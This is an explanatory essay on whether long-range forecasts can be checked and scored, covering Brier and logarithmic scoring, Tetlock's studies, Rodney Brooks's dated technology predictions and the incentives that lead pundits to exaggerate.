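# Can the long-run future be predicted usefully? Checkable forecasts and distant speculation

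## What makes a forecast checkable?

Long-range forecasting tries to predict what will happen ten or more years ahead, such as how many people will live on Earth, which countries will own nuclear weapons, or when a machine will do some job that now takes a person. Governments, companies and scientists do it because some of their decisions, such as where to put a reservoir or which research to fund, prove right or wrong only decades later. Their methods range from equations to little more than informed intuition. Other writers make claims about centuries or millennia ahead. People have long argued about whether any of these predictions deserve trust. The argument is hard to settle because few people go back to check old forecasts, and those who do find many of them too vague to check.

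The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and the date it is about. A short-range forecast comes due within about five years, and a long-range one after ten or more. A far-future claim is about a time so distant that nobody alive today could be held accountable for it. To settle a forecast is to judge, once it is due, whether it came true.

A forecast is checkable if strangers could settle it and agree on the verdict without having to ask the author what it meant. The full version has four parts:

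1. An event, which will either have happened or not.
2. A date by which it is to happen.
3. A settling rule, written in advance, which names the measurement or source that will decide and covers the doubtful cases.
4. A probability, which gives the forecaster's confidence as a number.

A forecast can be judged true or false if it names an event, a date and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. But the verdict is hard to interpret unless the forecast also gives a probability. A forecaster who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence in each forecast, but badly if they claimed 90%.

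### Two old forecasts

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, collects old forecasts, some that a grader can judge and some that no grader can. One from 1972 was "The CO2 concentration will reach 380 ppm by the year 2000" (ppm means parts per million of air). It gives an event and a date. It doesn't say how to settle the forecast, but there is an obvious way, because scientists have measured carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii since 1958. The annual mean there for 2000 was 369.71 ppm, according to NOAA (2024), the US agency that publishes the record, so the forecast was false. Carbon Brief's *The 50th anniversary of a remarkable global-warming prediction* gives 367 ppm for 2000, which also makes the forecast false.

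The 1972 forecast was wrong but not foolish, and marking it simply "false" obscures this. The concentration in 1972 was about 327 ppm, so the forecast implied a rise of some 53 ppm. The actual rise was 42 ppm, and the level passed 380 ppm in 2006. Even a forecast about something as measurable as a gas needs a rule for settling whether it came true. If the forecast had been for 2005, when the annual mean was 379.98 ppm with an uncertainty of 0.12, people could have argued about rounding. The forecast also gave no probability, so nobody can tell whether its author was nearly certain or only leaning that way.

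A forecast from 1964 reads: "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988." Muehlhauser asks how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable. A pilot who wants tomorrow's wind and a farmer who wants next month's rain could look at the same weather service in 1988 and disagree in good faith about whether the 1964 forecast had come true.

This forecast comes from *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), which describes an exercise at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The exercise used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. One panel received a list of 49 possible breakthroughs, and each member estimated how likely each was in successive stretches of years. Gordon and Helmer used those estimates to work out the year by which each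 expert gave a breakthrough an even chance of happening. For "reliable weather forecasts", the median was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988.

So those two years measured how far the experts disagreed about the even-odds date, not when the panel expected the event to happen. A quarter of the panel put that date later than 1988. The original forecast had a date and a probability, which is more than the 1972 carbon dioxide forecast had, but it did not define an event.

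When the panel split over an item, Gordon and Helmer sometimes suspected the phrasing and rewrote it. "Personality control drugs" had a median date of 2050 at first and 2000 after one rewording. After another round, in which the item had become the widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs to change specific personality traits, the median was 1983. The panel's membership changed between rounds, so Gordon and Helmer would not say that wording alone moved the date. They didn't reword the weather item because the panel already seemed to agree about it, but agreement on its date means little if each expert had a different event in mind.

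The weather item fails what forecasters call the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what you meant. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts on whether a given country would "officially declare itself in possession of nuclear weapons" and back the declaration with at least one verifiable test explosion. That wording excludes a country like Israel, which does not acknowledge its arsenal. Because people could still dispute what counts as a declared nuclear power, the researchers also checked how much the scores would change if they recoded the disputed outcomes.

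Long-range forecasts can also be hard to check because the statistics a forecaster had in mind may no longer exist in the same form when the date arrives. Muehlhauser cites a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The forecast is precise, but one of the two sources graders found counted people from age 15, and the two sources' figures also conflicted.

### Scenarios and projections

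Many statements about the future are not forecasts, and it is unfair to judge them as if they were. The *Annex I Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a consistent set of assumptions about things like prices and the rate of technological change. Scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". A planner can correctly write four of them for the same decade, knowing that at most one will come true.

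A projection describes what would happen if its assumptions held. Climate modellers, for example, assume a path of future emissions and calculate the warming that would result. If the world then emits much more or much less, the projection has not failed, because its assumption was not met. A grader can still test the underlying model by feeding in the emissions that actually occurred and comparing the result with the temperature record. According to the World Bank's climate glossary, a projection becomes a prediction when someone calls it "most likely". That seems right, because anyone who does so is also claiming that the assumptions are likely to hold, and can be wrong about that.

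Writers use the word "forecast" differently. Gordon and Helmer used "forecasting" for mapping out possible futures and "predicting" for naming a single one. Their forecasts are therefore closer to what the IPCC would call scenarios, even though they include dates and probabilities. It is safer to judge a forecast by what its author committed to than by its label.

### Scoring a run of forecasts

A single probabilistic forecast provides very little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, because events with a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Grading a forecaster requires many forecasts and a rule for combining their results.

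The most common rule comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and then averaging over all the forecasts. In symbols, a forecast f with outcome x costs (f − x)². Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and lower is better. (Brier himself added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.)

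Suppose two of ten events happen. Anna gives each of the ten a 20% chance. Her squared error is 0.8², or 0.64, for each of the two that happen and 0.2², or 0.04, for each of the other eight. These add up to 1.6, so her Brier score, the average squared error, is 0.16. Boris gives 70% to the two that happen and 10% to the rest. His squared error is 0.09 for each of the two and 0.01 for each of the other eight. These add up to 0.26, so his Brier score is 0.026.

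Boris's forecasts are clearly more useful than Anna's, although hers are better calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Anna's is perfect, because she said 20% and 20% of the events happened. Boris is slightly off, since everything he put at 70% happened and nothing he put at 10% did. But his forecasts show discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't, while Anna's give no indication of which two events to expect.

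The Brier score splits exactly along these lines:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the events. It is the base rate (how often events of this kind happen) times one minus the base rate, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Anna has no calibration error and no discrimination, so she scores 0.16. Boris has a discrimination of 0.16, the most these events allow, which cancels the uncertainty and leaves only his calibration error of 0.026 as his score. Tetlock and colleagues use the same split but call discrimination "resolution". Ten forecasts are far too few to judge anyone's calibration. Two events that each have a true 70% chance will both happen about half the time, so these results don't yet show that Boris is underconfident.

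A longer series of forecasts starts to show a meaningful pattern. Brier tabulated 85 real forecasts of rain. Rain followed 7% of those that put its chance below 20%, but only half of those that put it at 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but they overstated the chance of rain when they felt sure of it. Brier advised correcting this by adjusting the scale.

Brier worried most about forecasters who would "play the system" by shading their stated probabilities to get a better score. His rule removes that incentive. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30. Any other number also gives a higher expected penalty than 70%. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and some sensible-looking rules lack it. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and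 outcome, without squaring, stating 70% would give an expected penalty of 0.42 and stating 100% only 0.30, so the forecaster would expect to score better by exaggerating.

A score means little without a baseline, a simple method that a forecaster must beat to show skill. Saying 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Saying "no change", which means 0% for every event, scores 0.20 on the ten events above. Anna stated the base rate of 20% each time, and her 0.16 is the best score anyone can get without telling one event from another. This is a demanding standard because nobody knows the base rate of future events beforehand, as Tetlock and colleagues say of their own base-rate baseline, which was calculated with hindsight. A forecaster who had guessed 30% instead of 20% would have scored 0.17.

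Baselines also help show when a good score comes from easy questions. Muehlhauser points out that anyone can look very well calibrated by repeatedly giving 50% to heads on a fair coin. Rare events cause a subtler version of this problem. If only 2% of some class of events happen, a person who says 2% every time will score about 0.02, which beats Boris's 0.026 but takes no skill. Raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore hardly comparable.

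The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, also a proper rule. A forecaster who gives an event probability f scores −ln(f) if it happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm and lower is again better. The two rules penalize mild errors similarly, but the logarithmic rule penalizes confident errors much more heavily. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores 0.81 on the Brier rule, and one who gave it 99% scores 0.98. On the logarithmic rule, the score doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. At 100%, the Brier score is only 1, while the logarithmic score is infinite, which Tetlock and colleagues describe as "a loss of all credibility for eternity". To keep their averages finite, they reset forecasts of 0% to 1% and forecasts of 100% to 99%.

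The choice of rule can change who wins. Here are the ten events again, with "no change" entered as 1%:

| Forecasts for the ten events | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for the two that happened, 10% for the rest | 0.026 | 0.16 |
| 20% each time | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 1% each time ("no change") | 0.196 | 0.93 |
| 50% each time | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The "no change" forecast scores better than a constant 50% forecast under the Brier rule, but worse under the logarithmic rule because it was nearly certain and wrong twice. The choice of rule matters for long-run forecasts because many of the questions people care about concern unlikely disasters. If one happens, forecasters who gave it a 1% and a 0.1% chance get nearly the same Brier score (0.980 and 0.998) but clearly different logarithmic scores (4.6 and 6.9).

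### The dispute

People can accept all of these tools and still disagree about how far ahead they are worth using. Tetlock and colleagues describe two camps. Radical Sceptics hold that accidents and small errors compound over time, so long-range forecasting of world politics soon becomes hopeless, even for experts. Moderate Meliorists agree that accuracy tends to fall with distance but think the rate depends on the subject. They don't expect anyone to name the US president 25 years ahead, but they think a knowledgeable person might say something useful about national borders or the list of nuclear powers, which change slowly. To challenge the Sceptics, Meliorists need only find a few subjects on which forecasters beat a decent baseline at long range. However, the questions have to be hard enough for success to show skill, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that it was easy to see Pakistan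 as a likelier nuclear power than Iceland.

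## Why ask that a forecast come due within the forecaster's lifetime?

Sceptics and Meliorists can only argue from forecasts that somebody has checked against the outcome, and nobody alive today will live to check a forecast for the year 2300. Some people therefore conclude that a forecast deserves attention only if it comes due within the forecaster's lifetime.

Forecasters can learn from their mistakes if their forecasts come due while they are alive. A weather forecaster who says 80% too often finds out within months and can adjust, but someone who forecasts the year 2150 won't live to see the result and correct any bias. People also take more care when they could lose a job or a bet by being wrong, and they face no such risk if the forecast comes due after they die. Finally, listeners need some way to choose whom to believe. Most of them can't judge an argument about fusion power or robot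 hands on its merits, but they can count how many of a person's earlier forecasts came true, as long as some came due during that person's lifetime.

These are good reasons to distrust a forecaster who has no track record, but weaker reasons to ignore a particular forecast. The forecast that fusion will supply a tenth of the world's electricity by 2080 would pass the test if a 20-year-old made it, but fail if a 60-year-old made it from the same evidence.

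The rule also lumps together claims that nobody could ever test and claims that nobody can test yet. "Machines will eventually surpass us" has no date, so nothing could ever prove it wrong, but its author could easily fix it by adding a date and saying what "surpass" means. "Nobody will live permanently on Mars before 2200" is already specific enough to test, though we may have to wait until 2200 to find out whether it is true. Some claims are harder to fix. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, argues in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks 2023) that when an imagined technology is far enough from today's, nobody knows its limits. People can then credit it with any power they like, as if it were magic, and nothing they say about it is falsifiable.

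A forecast that extends beyond its author's life may still be proved wrong during it. The forecast that people will not settle on Mars before 2200 would fail if they settled there tomorrow, though nobody could confirm it until 2200. A forecast that they will settle there by 2200 could come true at any time before then, but it can't fail early.

### Three rounds in one life

A lifetime has room for three rounds of twenty-year forecasts, made at 20, 40 and 60 and each checked twenty years later. The economist Robin Hanson makes this point in *On Futurism*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, in reply to the common claim that futurists like to forecast twenty years ahead because their careers will be over by then. We could listen most closely to the eighty-year-olds who had done well in all three rounds. But Hanson guessed that, unless they had some other source of status, people would mostly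 dismiss them as "lucky old codgers" as soon as they disagreed with the current fashion.

Even if people do listen, the results come late. Someone who makes twenty-year forecasts at ages 20, 40 and 60 gets the results at 40, 60 and 80, and so has only two chances to apply what they have learned. The full record isn't available until they are 80, and a new twenty-year forecast made then would come due at 100. The forecasters with the longest records are therefore the least likely to live to see their next forecast checked.

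A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested overlapping rounds, with revisions every five or ten years and new forecasts added all the time. Someone who made a batch every year from age 20 to 60 would have 41 batches instead of three. But they would still wait until age 40 for the first result, and neighbouring batches would cover nearly the same period. Twenty-year forecasts made in 2000 and 2001 have 19 years in common, and one war or invention could determine how both turn out.

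### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He complained that pundits could make wild claims about AI with "no responsibility for being right or wrong", and he wanted people to be able to hold him accountable for his own forecasts. He promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he would be 95 and, he suspected, too tired to keep arguing about them.

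He gave no probabilities, so nobody can work out his calibration or a Brier score. He used these labels instead:

| Label | Meaning | Number | Verdict if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| NET (no earlier than) a year | It will not happen before that year | 36 | Right |
| NIML (not in my lifetime) | It will not happen before 2050 | 6 | Right |
| BY a year | It will happen by that year | 10 | Wrong |
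| A year alone | It will happen in that year | 1 | Wrong |

The 43 entries have 53 labels in total, because some entries have several. Brooks expected robots that could get around almost any US home to appear in labs no earlier than 2026, as expensive products no earlier than 2030 and as affordable ones no earlier than 2035.

Brooks has kept his promise so far, marking forecasts each January as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. By January 2023 he had marked 14 as accurate, one as too pessimistic and one as too optimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks 2026), he concluded that his forecasts had held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall. That amused him, because many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

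On 26 July 2026 Brooks published a revision, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks 2026). He retired the long tables and marked seven more forecasts, which left 19 of the 53 labels open, none dated before 2030. He will keep writing a review every January and return to each remaining forecast when its date comes up.

Brooks's record is less impressive given that 42 of the 53 labels, or 79%, would have come true even if every technology on his list had stalled on the day he posted it. Someone who predicted "no change" for everything would match him on all of his successful "no earlier than" forecasts. He can beat that baseline only on the other 11 labels.

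Brooks predicted that the first freeway lane reserved for driverless cars would come no earlier than 2021. It didn't come, so he called himself "technically correct". But nobody was working on one, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks 2022) he asked whether he deserved any credit for forecasts like that. He changed the mark for this one to "too optimistic".

In his defence, many people in 2018 did expect these things to happen soon. SpaceX planned to send two paying customers around the Moon in late 2018, while Brooks predicted that this would happen no earlier than 2020. Brooks had also collected 23 forecasts by industry leaders about self-driving cars, and none of the 17 that had come due by the end of 2021 was correct.

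Some of Brooks's own dates also had a real chance of being wrong. He had said that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. In late 2022 their sales were up 68% on a year earlier, and he calculated that growth of 50% a year would take them to 30% in 2026. But growth slowed, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. Anyone who believed Brooks over the companies did better, but so did anyone who said "no" to everything, so these successes can't show that he knew which technologies would arrive.

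The "by" forecasts can show that, at least in principle. Eight of the ten are closed, and six of those came true. Two of the successes are solid. A private company flew people on a suborbital flight by the end of 2018 (Virgin Galactic, on 13 December), and a US rocket put people into orbit by 2021 (SpaceX, in 2020). Three others were about whether academics and journalists would start discussing the limits of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Brooks judged those himself, and one was dated 2017, which was already over when he published it. The two failed forecasts were for a second US company to put people into orbit by 2022 and for suborbital tourist flights to run more than once a week by 2026.

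The sixth success depends heavily on who is judging. Brooks had forecast that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2022 he wrote that all the candidates so far, including a design called the transformer, seemed to derive from deep learning, and that if nothing else appeared he would probably have to give himself a bad grade. By January 2026 he was calling the forecast correct, on the grounds that large language models had become the next big thing in 2023. Those models are transformers, and he describes them in the same post as built on deep-learning networks.

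Brooks has had even more trouble with the word "driverless". In January 2019, a year after the original forecasts but before he had a serious candidate to judge, he wrote in *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks 2019) that the word ruled out a remote human operator as well as one inside the car. In 2022 he took three rides with Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, and called the service "truly driverless". Cruise later admitted that people had been intervening a few percent of the time. By January 2024 Brooks was putting "driverless" in quotation marks and writing about "(Not Really) Deployed Autonomous Ride Services".

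Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, came close to proving one of Brooks's forecasts wrong. He had said that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025, Brooks (2025) conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He created a new verdict, "hemming and hawing", instead of marking the forecast wrong. The verdict covers things that seem to have arrived but depend on people behind the scenes. He also pointed out that Waymo's pick-ups and drop-offs are less flexible than a human driver's. In October 2026, by contrast, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) invited anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa to hail "a fully autonomous ride".

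In July 2026 Brooks relaxed his definition to count Waymo's kind of service, but only for his forecast that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. To his credit, this makes that forecast easier to prove wrong. But he kept the old definition for the 2032 forecast, where relaxing it would have hurt him more. He could have prevented most of this trouble by specifying in 2018 how much remote help a driverless car may have.

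Brooks also marked the 50-city forecast as accurate some 17 months before its date. He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then quintuple in 2027. Within six weeks Waymo was in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), so it now has to grow about 3.6 times by the end of 2027, not five. He will probably still turn out to be right. But marking a forecast early is itself a forecast, and the numbers behind this one were soon out of date. Six of the seven forecasts he marked that day were "no earlier than" claims that had not yet come due.

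Brooks scores his forecasts honestly, but he made a clerical error. His original post gave 2022 as the earliest date for the first driverless taxi service, while his later tables list 2021. The error doesn't seem to have changed a verdict, and readers can catch it because he left the original post online.

Brooks seems to have learned from the feedback. When he reviewed the freeway-lane forecast, and a similar one about garages where cars park themselves, he realised he had assumed other people would see the sense in his preferred approach and work on it. He also came to expect slower progress in general. But his newer forecasts are harder to check than his old ones. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he wrote that the dexterity of deployable robots "will remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Strangers couldn't judge whether that was true without asking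 him what counts as pathetic.

### How much can 60 forecasts show?

Imagine a forecaster who avoids all of these problems. She makes 20 clear yes-or-no forecasts in each of Hanson's three rounds, 60 in all, on questions where a coin flip would be right half the time. Her true hit rate is 60%, modestly better than chance.

She should expect to get 36 right, against 30 for the coin. The coin's score has a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.9, so her expected lead of 6 is only about 1.5 standard deviations. A coin would get 36 or more right about 8% of the time. To reach a score that a coin would reach less than 5% of the time, she needs 37. She has only about a 45% chance of getting there, so she is more likely than not to fail the test after sixty years of careful work.

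A forecaster with a true hit rate of 60% has an expected lead over coin-flipping of 0.2 × √n standard deviations, where n is the number of forecasts. She would need 100 forecasts for an expected lead of two standard deviations and 225 for a lead of three. Greater skill is much easier to detect, since 60 forecasts give an expected lead of 3.1 standard deviations at a true hit rate of 70% and 4.6 at 80%. So a lifetime is long enough to identify an excellent forecaster, but it is often too short to identify a fairly good one.

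All of this assumes that the outcomes are independent, and they rarely are. By Brooks's account, one appointment affected two of his space forecasts. Jared Isaacman, who had bought two private orbital flights, became head of NASA in December 2025. Orbital tourism lost a leading customer, which made Brooks more likely to be right that regular paid orbital flights would not start before 2027. Isaacman also welcomed competition to land the next astronauts on the Moon. Blue Origin paused its suborbital tourist flights to concentrate on the Moon, which ended any chance that Brooks's forecast of frequent suborbital flights by 2026 would come true.

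Even weak links matter a lot. If ρ is the correlation between any two of a forecaster's results (right or wrong), then n forecasts are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 60 forecasts are worth about 15, and our forecaster's expected lead falls from 1.5 standard deviations to 0.8. Asking her more questions about the same decades barely helps, because at that correlation even a million forecasts are worth fewer than 20 independent ones.

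### Lucky survivors

A good track record is weaker evidence of skill when many people forecast and we hear only about the winners. If 1,000 people each answer 60 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, there is about a 74% chance that at least one of them gets 42 or more right, which is a lifetime hit rate of at least 70% without any skill.

Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 have a true hit rate of 60% and the other 950 are guessing. About 22 of the skilled forecasters will score 37 or more, but so will about 44 of the guessers. Hanson was complaining about the audience when he guessed that people would dismiss a successful eighty-year-old as a lucky old codger, but in this group they would be right about two times out of three.

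A second set of 60 questions would mostly separate the skilled forecasters from the guessers, since about ten of the skilled forecasters would pass again and only about two of the guessers. But the second set would take another sixty years. It also helps only if somebody recorded all 1,000 people at the start, because forecasters who do badly tend not to publicize their results. For that reason, the best feature of Brooks's project is that he announced it before he knew how it would turn out.

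### Scorekeepers who outlive the forecaster

One objection to this requirement is that other people can settle a forecast after its author has died. If the wording is clear enough, strangers can settle the RAND panel's 1964 forecasts whether or not any of the panellists is alive. An institution could go on scoring forecasts for centuries. This wouldn't teach a dead forecaster anything or make them feel responsible, but later people could learn which methods work. It would also help with linked outcomes in a way that extra questions can't, because it would add new periods of history.

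In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that technologies such as domestic electricity and container shipping took over 50 years of large-scale use, "essentially a human lifetime", to reshape the world's economy. If he is right, requiring forecasts to come due within the forecaster's lifetime would exclude many forecasts about the largest effects of new technology.

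But an institution can outlive its forecasts without ever checking them. At the 1939 World's Fair, General Motors promised self-driving cars for 1960, and it promised them again at the 1964 fair. Brooks found these promises in Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*, not in a review by General Motors of its own forecasts. He had taken his list of industry leaders' forecasts from a website about driverless cars that was last updated in late 2018, before most of those forecasts had come due.

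## What rewards long-range claims that nobody will check?

General Motors got publicity in 1939 for its picture of 1960, whether or not that picture proved accurate. Most people who make claims about the distant future are also rewarded early, with audiences, speaking fees or book advances, decades before anyone can check the claims, if anyone ever does.

Vague wording protects long-range claims even if someone does check them. In 2012 Elon Musk said that China's property crisis would "explode in a way that makes ours look puny" and that China couldn't hide it for much longer. Evergrande, one of China's biggest developers, defaulted nine years later. An admirer could call the prediction correct, and a critic could reply that nine years is longer than Musk implied. Greenberg and M.'s *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future* took the remark to mean that the crisis would come soon. It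 left out predictions with no deadline at all.

Forecasters also benefit from misremembering their own predictions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting probabilities from experts on politics and economics. Menand reports in *Everybody's an Expert* that once these experts knew the outcome, they routinely misremembered the probabilities they had given. If a forecaster said only that something "could well happen", there is no number to check the memory against.

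### Why audiences don't check

Greenberg and M. found 43 predictions by Musk whose deadlines had passed, and only seven (16%) came true on time. Musk has said he aims for dates he has a 50% chance of meeting. He had 218 million followers on X when they wrote, so he has kept a large audience despite his poor record. But most of those people presumably follow him because of his companies and wealth, not because they think he forecasts well.

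That fits Hanson's claim on Overcoming Bias that almost everyone known for their thoughts about the future first gained status in some other field. He adds that people without such status get almost no hearing. Musk and Brooks both fit this pattern. Alvin Toffler is at least a partial exception, since he was a magazine journalist until his book *Future Shock* made him famous in 1970. Hanson offers no data, so his claim is best read as an insider's impression.

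Hanson also thinks that few people care about the future "except as a place to tell morality tales" about who is good and bad today. A story in which greedy companies or meddling regulators ruin the world by 2100 lets the audience take sides now, whether or not it comes true. In the Overcoming Bias post *Beware Futurism As Political Allegory*, he argues that people should expect to have less coherent opinions about choices they will face later, after learning more, than about choices they make often. Firm moral opinions about the choices of people in 2200 are therefore a little suspicious.

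One essay in *Boston Review* classified futurists by whether they were optimists and whether they expected a singularity, a point at which machine intelligence transforms everything. The blogger Scott Alexander complained, in Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017), that the essay purported to explain what to think about the future without making a real argument. Hanson's account could mislead people in the same way, because knowing why someone likes a forecast doesn't tell you whether it is wrong.

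Even people who pay for forecasts often don't check them. In Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy* (2011), Hanson describes trying to sell companies internal prediction markets, in which employees forecast things like sales and completion dates. Most of the companies accepted that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate, but turned him down. A reporter also told him that a large media firm in Washington had dropped a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers weren't interested.

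Hanson's explanation is that managers need support for their projects more than accurate forecasts. If a project fails, a record of respected colleagues' doubts makes its manager an easy scapegoat. These are anecdotes from someone with a product to sell, and the companies may have had other reasons. But the behaviour isn't new. In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and Tetlock describe how the economist Kenneth Arrow found during the Second World War that the US army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

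### Fame and accuracy

Tetlock's experts included people who forecast great booms or disasters ten years ahead. *The problem with punditry* reports how they did between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave an average probability of about 65% to rosy outcomes, such as a Dow Jones index of 36,000, and 15% of those outcomes happened. The pessimists gave about 70% to bleak ones, such as the break-up of Canada, and 12% happened. If every optimist's forecast had been exactly 65% and every pessimist's exactly 70%, their Brier scores would have been 0.38 and 0.44. Both groups would have done better by giving every outcome a 50% chance, which scores 0.25.

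Tetlock thinks the media reward this sort of overclaiming. He calls experts who explain everything with one big theory hedgehogs, and those who combine many ideas and qualify their conclusions foxes. Hedgehogs made more mistakes than foxes but got more attention. A television producer who wants viewers would rather book a guest who says radicals are about to seize Saudi Arabia than one who says coups are rare.

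Fame and poor forecasting are more loosely related than the business journalist Geoffrey Colvin implied in Colvin (2006), *Ditch the 'Experts'*, when he summed up the finding as "The more famous the experts, the worse they performed." In Tetlock (2006), *Expert political judgment*, more balanced thinkers were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation, so plenty of prominent experts must be balanced thinkers. Tetlock also suspects that cause runs both ways, with overconfident people attracting attention and also seeking it out. Either way, being on television is at best no evidence that someone forecasts well.

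### Standing out and blending in

Forecasters can have reasons to exaggerate even when they are fully informed and somebody checks their forecasts. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists who all know the true odds and still publish different forecasts. In the working-paper version, employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity that comes from being right when others are wrong.

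Suppose 100 economists forecast next year's growth and agree on the probabilities below. Those who get the figure right share publicity worth $100,000 equally.

| Growth | Probability | Economists choosing it if only accuracy pays | Economists choosing it if only publicity pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0 | 5 |
| 1% | 25% | 0 | 25 |
| 2% | 40% | 100 | 40 |
| 3% | 25% | 0 | 25 |
| 4% | 5% | 0 | 5 |

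If all 100 economists forecast 2%, each has a 40% chance of a $1,000 share of the prize, which is worth $400 on average. An economist who switches to 4% has only a 5% chance of being right but would win the whole prize, so switching is worth $5,000 on average. Others follow until no one can gain by switching. That happens when the share of economists at each figure equals the probability that the figure is right, and every forecast is then worth $1,000 on average. At that point, ten of the 100 are publishing a figure that they think has only a 5% chance of being right.

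Laster and colleagues tested the idea on 1,197 year-ahead forecasts of US growth published between 1976 and 1995. They expected independent forecasters, who depend on publicity, to differ most from the average forecast, and industrial companies, which use forecasts for planning, to differ least. The independents differed from the average by 0.82 percentage points and the industrial companies by 0.37. Mitchell and Pearce, in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, found signs of the same pattern in a Wall Street Journal panel.

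Another possible explanation is that economists with unusual opinions are more likely to start their own firms. The type of employer also explained only 10% of the variation in how far forecasts strayed. But straying was a poor way to achieve accuracy. Over the whole period, the average forecast was more accurate than the forecasts of all but one of the 38 firms with long records.

Concern for reputation can also make forecasts more alike, as Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2% and a forecaster's private research points to 4%. If she trusts the two equally, her honest forecast is 3%, and a client who knows how she works can infer that her research pointed to 4%. But she expects growth of about 3%, so she will probably look better informed if the client thinks her research pointed to 3%. To give that impression,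 she forecasts 2.5%.

Clients who understand this stop taking her figures at face value. In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen derive, forecasts are no longer biased towards the common view, but the wish to look like a good forecaster still makes them less informative than honest ones would be. In a winner-take-all contest, she would instead move away from the common view and forecast more than 3%, because she would share the prize with fewer rivals if growth turned out to be high.

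The two theories predict different errors. Unusually high forecasts should tend to be too low if forecasters shade towards the common view, and too high if they exaggerate. The studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite found that such forecasts tended to be too high. Honest overconfidence would produce the same pattern, so the data don't prove that anyone exaggerates on purpose.

Both models concern forecasts that can be checked soon enough to affect the forecaster's pay. With a thirty-year forecast, any penalty for being wrong or reward for being right comes too late to matter much. Laster and colleagues mention an alternative that doesn't depend on outcomes, which they call the Rolodex hypothesis. In this account, journalists want a range of opinions, so they keep contact cards for someone reliably optimistic and someone reliably pessimistic, and call them whether or not they have ever been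 right. Of the three theories, this one seems to fit far-future claims best.

### One spectacular success

A bold forecaster who turns out to be right can keep a reputation for it for years. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that a correct forecast of an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgment. People who weigh all the evidence rarely forecast extreme events, because such events are rare, while people who overreact to a hunch forecast them often and are occasionally right.

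In a hypothetical group, half the forecasters are careful and half are wild, and a crash comes one year in twenty. The careful forecasters predict a crash in 2% of years, and half of those forecasts are right, so they correctly predict a crash in 1% of years. The wild forecasters predict a crash in 40% of years, more or less at random, and one in twenty of those forecasts is right, so they correctly predict a crash in 2% of years. Two out of three successful crash forecasts then come from the wild forecasters, whose crash forecasts are wrong 95% of the time.

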